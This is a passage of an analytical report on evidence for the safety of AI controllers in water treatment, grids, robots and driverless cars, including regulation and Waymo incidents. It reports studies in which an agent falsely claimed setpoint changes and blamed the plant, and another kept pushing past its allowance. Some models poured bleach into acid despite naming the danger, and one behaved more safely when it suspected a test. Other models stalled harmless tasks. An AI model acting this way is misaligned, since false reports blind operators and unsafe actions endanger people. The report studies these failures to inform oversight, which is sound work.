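The National Academies' main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and seldom work together. As a result, the Academies say, companies have put systems into public use without ensuring that they are safe. A safety case is a document both groups can work on together, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

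### How much a clean test record can prove

Road testing seems the most direct evidence, but the rule that testers need about three times as many failure-free hours as they want to claim applies to miles too. It comes from a short calculation. Suppose a car has a small chance *p* of a failure in each mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would therefore have been unlikely, and testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*. The table compares this limit with the record of human drivers in the United States:

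| Miles without a failure | Failure rate supported, at 95% confidence | Human record for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | One in about 17,000 miles | |
| 500,000 | One in about 167,000 miles | |
| 1.6 million | One in about 530,000 miles | Crashes recorded by police |
| 275 million | One in about 92 million miles | Deaths |

The crash figure comes from about six million police-recorded crashes a year over some 3.2 trillion miles. The death figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, which used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The death rate has risen and fallen since then but is still a little over one. Automotive Fleet reported on 1 December 2026 that the rate for the first half of the year was the second lowest on record for a half-year.

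A test of 50,000 miles cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver, even for ordinary crashes. Comparing death rates would take 275 million miles, more than 5,000 times as far. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over 12 years to cover that distance.

This doesn't mean the car is dangerous. The test can't be used to distinguish a very safe car from a mediocre one, because both could drive 50,000 miles without a crash. Any failure weakens the limit further. One failure raises it from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so 500,000 miles with one failure support a limit of only one failure in about 105,000 miles.

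The calculation requires independent trials as well as realistic test conditions. Engineers can easily overstate *n* by counting trials that are nearly identical. In the chlorine example, a model that predicts a dose every five minutes makes about 210,000 predictions in two years. Even with that many, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.5 dangerous doses a year, or one every eight months. Predicting every minute would produce five times as many predictions, but from the same storms and seasons.

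Developers therefore also use evidence that arrives faster. They can simulate rare events, stage them on a test track, or count warning signs such as hard braking. For each kind of evidence, they need to argue separately that it reflects how safe the car is. A simulation is reliable only if it models pedestrians accurately, and hard braking may show that a car drives badly or that it reacted well to somebody else's mistake.

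### What the law requires before use

California has gone furthest in writing safety cases into its rules for AI on public roads. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted regulations on 28 April 2026 that require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial driverless service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The first two rows of the table give the same distances, but California sets them as minimum experience and does not require them to be free of crashes. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) allows a heavy vehicle to cover up to 400,000 of the miles in each phase outside California.

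The January draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also requires the manufacturer to describe its safety case, which must show that the driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The evidence must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The draft lists 14 core elements, including remote assistance, maintenance and the vehicle's interactions with emergency crews.

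California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so manufacturers must state which standards and methods they used. They describe how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department may consult outside experts. Submitting a description saves work for both sides, but an official who reads only that may not notice, for example, that a claim rests on evidence from two floods.

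The department also changed the data it collects. Companies used to report every time the automated system was switched off, but these reports were a poor measure of safety because cautious test drivers often took over when nothing was wrong. Companies now report failures that keep the system from driving reliably, along with hard braking and vehicles stuck in traffic lanes. The regulations also give emergency officials new powers to keep driverless cars away from incidents. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

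The European Union has postponed the main duties in its AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems, including safety components in public utilities and road traffic, will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, and make it accurate and open to human oversight. They will have to show compliance in technical documentation, which resembles a safety case but follows a fixed list. For critical infrastructure, providers will generally assess their own compliance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

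Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management.

The same law changed the definition of a safety component because the old wording risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new text, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or performance optimisation. But any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" still counts as a safety component.

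A chlorine dosing model seems to meet that test, even if its vendor sells it as a way to save chemicals. However, an explanatory passage in the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems, such as water pressure monitors, that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A company could argue that a dosing model is part of the plant's normal operation and so falls outside this description. The stricter reading fits the binding text better, but regulators and courts have not yet settled the question.

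In the United States, the main federal text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers only the federal government's own use of AI, so it applies to a federal dam but not to a city waterworks that buys the same software. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies are to presume that AI is high-impact if it controls safety-critical functions of dams, power grids, emergency services or traffic control. They must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the AI, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

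Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation requires nuclear operators to have written safety cases as a condition of their site licences, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission require detailed safety analyses. In September 2024 the three regulators published non-binding joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to start from established nuclear engineering practice and to apply more rigour where an AI's failure would have worse consequences or where it acts with more autonomy. They also want the surrounding system to keep the plant safe if an AI component fails, because there is no accepted way to calculate how often that will happen. So even regulators used to safety cases hesitate to rely on one for the AI alone.

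### Cases written to persuade

People who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may look for evidence that supports their claim and overlook evidence against it. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, the year after contractors finished a safety case for the fleet, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. He found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved.

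Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod safety case was badly done, and that anyone who checked it could have seen its faults. An assessor can ask which claims lack evidence and what would prove each one wrong, as the chlorine example does for floods. A bare statement that a system has passed its tests gives the assessor less to check. But this reply depends on the assessor having enough time, skill and independence. California's manufacturers sign their submissions under penalty of perjury, which discourages lying but does little to prevent honest overconfidence.

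Ringstad and colleagues raise a different concern, that current methods often test an AI model in isolation from the plant and its staff. They would assess AI as part of a plant's existing safety barriers, which are the equipment and tasks that prevent an accident or limit its effects. An AI system might be a barrier itself, monitor other barriers, or help operators carry out a safety task. Their criticism is fair for a safety case built on benchmark scores, but less so for AMLAS, which begins with the hazards of the whole system and ends with tests of the model inside that system.

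AI agents may also behave differently under evaluation than in service. A safety case for an agent would therefore need a separate claim that it will behave in service as it did in tests, and engineers have no established way to prove that.

### Models that change after approval

A safety case describes one version of a system, but developers of driverless cars revise their software frequently. Ringstad and colleagues contrast AI with traditional automation, which kept performing as it did when engineers approved it. They conclude that approval must continue throughout the system's life.

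California's rules only partly address this. A manufacturer needs approval for seven kinds of change, including a new area, a new type of road, a different vehicle model, later operating hours or a rise of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed. New software is not on the list, so a company could replace the model that recognises pedestrians without a new application.

Approving every update would take a great deal of work, and waiting for approval could leave vehicles with a known fault on the road. The California DMV expects manufacturers to refine their safety cases throughout a system's life, and it can demand information about incidents or restrict a fleet's size, area or hours. These powers mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act is stricter on paper, since it requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and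 documented in the original assessment are exempt, which gives developers a reason to define in advance how a model may change.

Updates also weaken the statistical evidence. After a major change, *n* goes back to zero unless the developer can show that the old miles still count. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day could collect 1.6 million miles in eight days. If the new version had no crashes over that distance, this would be enough to compare it with the human rate of police-recorded crashes. Collecting 275 million miles would take nearly four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

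## How often AI controllers breach limits in plants and in tests

How much protection an AI system needs depends partly on how often its commands go wrong. With the single-channel interlock described in the section on hardware, an accident happens about every 155 years if the AI issues one unsafe command a year, and about every 57 years if it issues one a day. Supporters of the four views often assume different rates without stating them. Evidence on the real rate comes from experiments and from utilities that already run AI, but so far neither source shows it directly.

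### K-water's plants

K-water first tried AI on chemical dosing at its Hwaseong plant, south-west of Seoul, in 2019 and 2020. A wider pilot there ended in April 2022, and by 2024 the company had extended the system to 43 large plants. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026) puts the number at 44. The system controls eight stages of treatment, from the intake valve to the ozone dose. K-water also exports the technology. *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, 2026) reports that K-water announced a contract for a second Vietnamese plant, in Hanoi, in October 2026.

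In the system Shin describes, sensors measure the turbidity (cloudiness), pH, temperature and electrical conductivity of the incoming water. A clustering algorithm assigns the water to one of ten types, including normal water, heavy rainfall and excessive algae. Regression models then predict the dose of coagulant, the equipment applies it, and the system adjusts the dose as new readings arrive.

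The sorting step may be a weak point. A clustering algorithm normally assigns every sample to some type, so it would treat water unlike anything in its training data as the type it most resembles, unless the designers added a test for unfamiliar samples. Hwaseong can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, so at full capacity a wrong dose lasting one five-minute interval would go into about 900 cubic metres of water.

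Neither K-water's web page nor Shin's slides give a maximum dose, a limit on how fast the dose may change, or a rule for returning to manual control. The plants may well have all three, since conventional dosing systems usually do. Shin lists "zero human error" among the benefits but gives no count of AI errors. Neither source mentions a dosing failure, but K-water produced both to promote the technology, so this is weak evidence that none has happened.

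### What outsiders have measured

K-water reports that the system cut chemical costs by more than 4 percent and electricity costs by more than 5 percent. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, says the same plant cut chemical use by 14 percent and power use by 10 percent, but doesn't state who measured this or what they compared it with. The page also projects savings of 9.5 billion won a year across 43 plants. K-water's own estimate, $6.79 million, is 9.4 billion won at the exchange rate Shin uses, so at least some of Blue Dot Network's figures probably came from K-water. Neither organisation gives figures for the quality of the treated water.

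Staff from water utilities in Japan, Taiwan, Thailand and Korea visited the Hwaseong plant in October 2024. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) describes human involvement in the AI's chemical dosing as "minimal". The plant had 25 employees, who worked shifts in teams of four. Employees were therefore present to take over, but the visit was too short to show how often they had to.

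The best outside measurement is of a different system, in which the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) uses seven AI models to predict a coagulant dose every hour and tries each prediction in a digital copy of the plant before applying it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, the system passed a 12-week official verification. It used 6.88 percent less chemical than previous methods, and turbidity, or cloudiness, stayed at or below 1 on the standard NTU scale.

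Twelve weeks of hourly predictions come to about 2,000 doses. Even if all were safe, the 3/*n* rule for clean test records would still allow for up to 13 dangerous doses a year. The twelve weeks may also not have included a flood. There is less evidence for Daejeon's system, because the 5 percent saving in coagulant that Asia Business Daily reports is the city's forecast.

Nearly all these figures concern savings, which are a poor guide to safety. A system could use 7 percent less of its chemicals and still order a dangerous dose twice a year. If operators used to add a little extra coagulant as a precaution, some of the saving may come from a smaller safety margin against underdosing.

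The record of these dosing models also wouldn't apply to language models, which are now reaching the same plants. 이 reports that the Korean company MakinaRocks is adding generative AI to the system at all 44 plants to support operators, on networks closed to the outside.

### Language models on a real air-handling plant

The closest we have to a field record for language models comes from a test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a chamber that several research groups use daily. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes 14 live runs in which AI agents could change the plant's setpoints to bring either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a narrow band. Most runs used GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and the others used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

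Every command went through a fixed software layer. It checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and how far and how fast the setpoint was moving. The agents reached the target band in 12 runs. They sent 61 commands, and the layer refused 25 of them:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The agent was not allowed to change that setpoint | 15 |
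| The setpoint would have moved too far in total | 9 |
| The single step was too large | 1 |

The 41 percent refusal rate overstates the danger, because Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not the limits or which setpoint they could use, so the agents had to learn both from refusals. Eleven of the 15 commands to a forbidden setpoint concerned the chilled water, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting along with the air temperature. An experienced operator might have tried the same thing. More worryingly, one agent kept asking for changes after it had used up its allowance, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

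The agents' reports were less reliable than their commands. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had never made. One agent sent no command for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it gave the plant as the cause. A supervisor who relied on the agent's account would have thought the chamber was under control, which is a problem for the view that people should command. Operators need readings that do not pass through the agent.

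Joo and Kim also gave four open-weight models nine situations replayed from the plant's records, each with a plausible misreading built in. The models avoided the misreading in about 60 percent of trials when given only the names and units of the sensors, and in 80 percent when given a written description of the plant. GLM-5.2, the largest model, avoided it in 98 percent of trials with the description. The agents could search records of past incidents, but did so in only four of 80 trials that asked them to diagnose a fault.

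### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers can't cause dangerous faults in a working plant, so they simulate them. For *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated plant that makes acetone, with ordinary controllers, alarms and 11 separate automatic safety functions. They tested 20 fault scenarios, such as failed pumps, a leaking drum and a loss of cooling. When nobody responded, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20, usually because a safety function tripped.

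Language models then took the part of the operator. Each could start a spare pump or change a setpoint, but could not bypass the safety functions. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking the models' commands before they took effect. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios still ended in a stop:

| Model | No check of consequences | Second opinion from the same model | Simulation of the result | Written rules | Rules and simulation |
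|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Checking made little difference for the first three models because they prevented most of the stops without it, and most of the remaining scenarios had no easy remedy. In the four that involved a loss of cooling, no single command available to the models would have kept the plant within its limits. The rules helped Llama, the smallest model, a great deal, although some of the benefit may have come from the feedback it received after each rejection.

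Checking mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act again every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted, because it had more chances to do damage. It stopped the plant in nine scenarios with no check, in 11 when it reviewed its own plans, and in five when the check was either simulation or written rules.

The number of these stops is closer to the demand rate on the safety functions than to a count of unsafe commands, since most of the stops show a safety function working as intended. An AI can raise the demand rate as well as lower it. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and the unchecked agent lowered its liquid-level target, which drained it faster. The plant tripped 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes if the agent had done nothing.

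Several features of the experiment make the AI look better than it might in a real plant. It was compared with a plant in which nobody responds to alarms. A real plant has operators, and nobody tested how many stops they would have prevented. The simulation that checked commands was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so it had none of the errors that let unsafe commands past TwinGridShield. The simulated plant also paused while the models computed their decisions. After one pump failed, the plant tripped in 6.9 minutes. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 6.8 minutes per decision on the researchers' hardware, so in real time its answer might have come too late.

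The models were also small, and better models would probably choose better commands. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

### Simulated power grids

Most grid experiments report whether an agent solved the problem but not how many unsafe commands it proposed. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) gave six models simulated grids with up to 29 simultaneous problems, such as overloaded lines and low voltages. The models could operate switches, add batteries or cut power to customers. Software tried each plan on a copy of the grid and reversed it if it didn't help. Four models solved every scenario, while two small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, solved 63 and 44 percent of them.

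An agent could propose many dangerous plans and still get a perfect score in this design, because the software discards the failures before anyone counts them. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many plans the software reversed. The score is good evidence that an agent with a simulator can find solutions, but it does not show how the same agent would perform if the simulator were wrong or absent.

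Two other grid systems provide even less evidence of how often AI controllers breach limits. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an agent that runs grid calculations for engineers and sends nothing to equipment, so its accuracy measures only how well it does analysis. Rafy chose the proportion of unsafe commands in the tests of TwinGridShield, so that proportion doesn't show how often an AI controller would issue them.

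A benchmark by Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, tests a skill that safe switching depends on, which is knowing which failures a grid could not withstand. On a standard grid with 46 lines that might fail, there are 1,035 possible pairs of failures. An agent could simulate 80 pairs and then had to name the 20 worst. The table gives the share of the worst 20 that each method found and reported, averaged over eight versions of the grid:

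| Method | Share of the worst 20 pairs |
|---|---|
| Rank pairs by how heavily loaded the lines already are | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1% |

A one-line rule beat the best language model, whose results also varied widely from one version to the next. GPT-5.5 could call up the rule's ranking with a tool, which is easy to provide, but still found fewer of the worst pairs than a script that followed the ranking. None of the models used the tool that would have let them rearrange generation to reduce the danger. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

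All of these grids are simplified. The benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues leaves out voltage, and none of the experiments includes a breaker that sticks or a line crew still at work when the agent tries to restore power.

### Robots asked to do dangerous things

The largest counts of unsafe actions by current models come from robot tests. These tests also reproduce an error that is hard to catch in public services, in which an ordinary command is dangerous only because of the system's current state. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models 11 harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. One instruction was to mix a buffer solution, but the two bottles held bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off chlorine gas when combined. Each model faced the same tasks in up to six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The study ran 11,480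 episodes in total, including harmless versions of each task.

Across all models, the share of hazardous episodes that ended in an unsafe action rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models account for the increase:

| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

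The closed models showed no such increase. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in 11 to 31 percent of episodes, depending on the setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 10 percent.

In 73 percent of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the danger before it acted, so ignorance of the hazard explains only some of these failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing bleach and acid would produce chlorine gas, poured anyway, and planned to mention the gas in its report. Seqwater faces the same hazard when a tanker delivers hypochlorite, and its unpowered socket prevents the mistake whether or not anyone recognises the danger. This supports the hardware view for hazards that engineers can list in advance.

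Caution also kept models from finishing some harmless tasks. When controlling the arm, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20 percent of these tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 28 percent, compared with 9 to 12 percent for the other models. Some of these failures came from the simulated arm, but often the model stopped to ask a question. That wastes a few minutes in a laboratory, but at a waterworks at night, an unanswered question about a dose could leave a town with poorly treated water.

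In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) asked seven closed models to carry out five hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 percent of the requests in text, but only 19 percent when they steered the gripper of a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. When three of them controlled the individual joints instead, they refused in 41 percent of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

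The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, because both studies included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Alt's robots could look up what a vessel contained and choose from ready-made actions such as "pick" and "pour", whereas Sun and colleagues' models usually had to recognise objects from camera images and work out the movements. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because naming the objects for the models in simulation left the refusal rate at 18 percent. The studies' measures also differ. Sun and colleagues count refusals, and a robot that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task. One of their tasks, stabbing a doll, is arguably harmless. These differences suggest that good behaviour in one robot interface is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

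In Sun and colleagues' results, simulators predicted the real refusal rate almost exactly for gripper control and within ten percentage points for joint control. Simulation may therefore be a fair guide to a model's decisions, even if it is a poor guide to how worn equipment will respond. One source of distortion is that a model sometimes treats the situation as a possible test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its output raised this possibility and in 39 percent of the others, so tests may make it look safer than it is.

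Two broader surveys, using cruder measures, found high rates of unsafe behavior. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot, and on average they complied with 54 percent. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested 13 models that turn instructions and images directly into movement. Under its strictest criterion, which counts almost any movement as unsafe, ten model families acted on hazardous inputs every time. This shows that these models hardly ever refuse, but some of the movements might not have hurt anyone.

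The researchers put a hazard into every scene they counted, so these percentages don't show how often models act unsafely in normal service. If one routine task in 10,000 contained a hidden hazard, a model that acted unsafely in 47 percent of such cases would do so about once in 21,000 tasks. At 10 percent, it would do so once in 100,000. The rate in service depends as much on how often such hazards come up as on the model's behaviour, and nobody has measured how often they come up in a waterworks or a control room.

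### Limits learned in training

Engineers can also try to train a controller to respect limits. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. A constrained version adds a second score that counts breaches of safety limits, and training has to keep this score low. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) applies this to a controller that changes the connections of a simulated grid with 118 connection points. It measures safety partly by the share of time steps with at least one overloaded line and the share with voltage out of range somewhere on the grid.

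Training makes breaches rarer but does not rule them out, as a runtime filter with a correct model does. For example, a trained controller that acted every five minutes and overloaded a line in 1 percent of its steps would cause about three overloads a day, so the operator would still need a filter or a protective trip as backup.

*HazardArena* (2026) tested a real robot on five families of tasks, each with two safe instructions and one matching hazardous one. A model trained only on safe tasks completed 39.6 percent of the hazardous tasks, compared with 46 percent of the safe ones. It had learned how to perform the movements but not when to withhold them. After further training that included refusals, it completed 0.4 percent of the hazardous tasks, or two in 500 trials, and performed about as well as before on the safe ones.

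This is a large improvement with almost no loss of usefulness. But the trials covered only five kinds of hazard, and the model might not refuse others. The robot also sometimes began a dangerous procedure and failed to finish it, so a low completion rate may partly reflect clumsiness, such as dropping objects, rather than refusal.

### The record that would settle the question

Operators already have most of the data needed to measure how often AI controllers breach limits. Any plant with limits on its setpoints can log which AI commands were rejected or reduced to stay within them, and why, as Joo and Kim did. If a utility published these counts every year, along with the total number of commands, engineers would have the figure they need to choose an interlock.

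A fleet as large as K-water's could produce strong evidence quickly. If 43 plants ran for a year without a dangerous dose, the same rule would support a rate of less than one in 14 years per plant, a much lower limit than KICT's 12 weeks can support. This assumes that the plants fail independently, but they use similar software and go through the same monsoon, so one unusual season could expose the same flaw in many of them at once.

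For counts of refused commands to be useful, utilities would also have to publish the limits, because a plant with tight limits will refuse more commands than one with loose limits even if their AI systems are equally good. They would need the same counts for human operators too. K-water presents its system as a solution to human error but doesn't say how often people make errors, so nobody can tell whether the AI is an improvement.

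The log would also miss some dangerous commands. A dose can be within its limits and still be wrong for the water, which would show up only in independent measurements of the treated water or in how often staff overrode the AI. The log would have shown no refused commands during the three hours when the agent reported five changes and made none. To catch a case like that, operators would have to log how long each reading stayed outside its target while the AI did nothing.

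## Driverless vehicles at emergency scenes and whether stopping is safe

Nearly all the protections described so far work by sending equipment to a safe state. For a driverless car, the obvious safe state is standing still, because a stationary car can't run anyone over and remote staff gain time to work out what is wrong. But a car stopped across a street can block traffic, including ambulances and fire engines, and delay help for someone a few streets away.

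### The federal letter of July 2026

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) reported "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders in a letter to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026. Over several months, it had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

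The letter calls this inability a "functional insufficiency", a term from "safety of the intended functionality", which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. If a car drives past a flare with every sensor working, its developers have to change what it can recognise or where it may drive, because there is no broken part to replace.

NHTSA also rejects the defence that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases". Emergencies begin without notice on streets where driverless cars are already driving, so a car company's safety case cannot exclude them from the operating conditions the way the water company in the earlier example could exclude floods.

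The letter asked developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month and mentioned the agency's enforcement powers. It does not name any company, give the number of incidents or set technical requirements. According to NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has also started work on national competency standards for driverless vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

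### Austin and Dallas

Most of the well-documented cases involve Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,500 cars in November 2026.

The first emergency call about a shooting at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas, came at 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026. The gunman killed three people and injured 15. City officials later described the response at a council meeting, The Austin Chronicle reported. About eight minutes after the call, a driverless Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer drove the car into a parking garage within 90 seconds of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

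Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances held up behind them. Police and firefighters used hand signals to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars did not move until responders reached Waymo's remote assistance staff.

Officials have not said how much time the ambulance on Nueces Street lost. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, the head of the local ambulance service says that crews reached the scene within 57 seconds, that more than 20 units responded, and that he does not believe the blockage affected any patient's outcome. This is good evidence that the car on Nueces Street did little harm, but weaker evidence about blocked ambulances in general, because most patients have only one ambulance on the way. The officials' reassurance concerned the first blockage,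 and they gave no separate estimate for the queue at Guadalupe.

At the end of May, a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in Dallas killed three people. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body camera footage in which a deputy constable finds an empty Waymo sitting sideways in the street. He tells it to go forward and reaches in to grab the steering wheel. The car then connects to a remote assistant, who asks him to wait. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant reports a problem with the system. The constable offers to move the car himself, and the assistant asks for his agency and badge number before he drives it away. This took about three and a half minutes.

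Waymo replied that the car was partway through a three-point turn and was yielding to traffic when the constable approached, and that the street "remained clear" as other vehicles passed. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* says the car partially blocked the route fire trucks needed. Both accounts could be true, since a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine. The constable said another engine was coming down the street with hoses as the assistant released the car to him. If so, the car may have delayed that engine little or not at all, but only because an officer had already spent more than three minutes dealing with it.

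In an earlier case, in Austin in October 2025, a Waymo vehicle entered a fire scene and backed over a hose, then became stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. Moving caused the problem here, so a simple rule to keep moving near emergencies would also cause problems.

### Recalls over when to stop and when to go

The four Waymo recalls in the table show how hard it is to get this balance right. The figures for the first two come from Waymo's filings, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November 2026 figures come from accounts of the filings in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

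| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Reported events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed school buses that were still showing stop signals | 12 citations | New software, November 2025 |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 13 entries | New software, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 entries | Still in development; no freeway driving meanwhile |
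| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after stopping for an officer's hand signal | One collision described | New software, finished 6 November |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of cars that slowed but did not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road.

The fault behind Waymo's school bus recall came from a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way. Waymo had programmed them not to impede "priority vehicles", a group that includes buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because they calculated that they might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. Under the remedy, staying stopped for the bus takes priority over getting out of the way.

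A developer cannot fix the Austin problem just by giving more weight to clearing the road, because that reduces blockages but also makes more cars leave too early. The car has to recognise which situation it is in, and NHTSA found that ability lacking.

The violations continued after the software update. The Austin school district told Waymo in November 2025 that the updates were not working as intended, and by April 2026 it had issued at least 25 citations since August. The violations also had more than one cause. A preliminary federal investigation found that in one January case, a remote assistance worker had wrongly told the car it could proceed.

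In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on nearly 3,000 vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

This does not settle whether the update helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix includes roughly nine months of school. Even if the update had cut the monthly rate of violations by three-quarters, there would have been slightly more in those nine months than in the two before. Waymo also runs more cars now. To judge the update, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed. The violations do show that the update did not make the cars obey the law reliably.

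### Closed freeways and police signals

The July 2026 filing describes a similar conflict between hazards. Waymo concluded that its cars had entered construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction work. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between cones marking a closed lane.

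One of the 13 entries happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so the software may have failed in fewer than 13 different situations. Seven cars in one day is still worse for a road crew than seven spread over a year.

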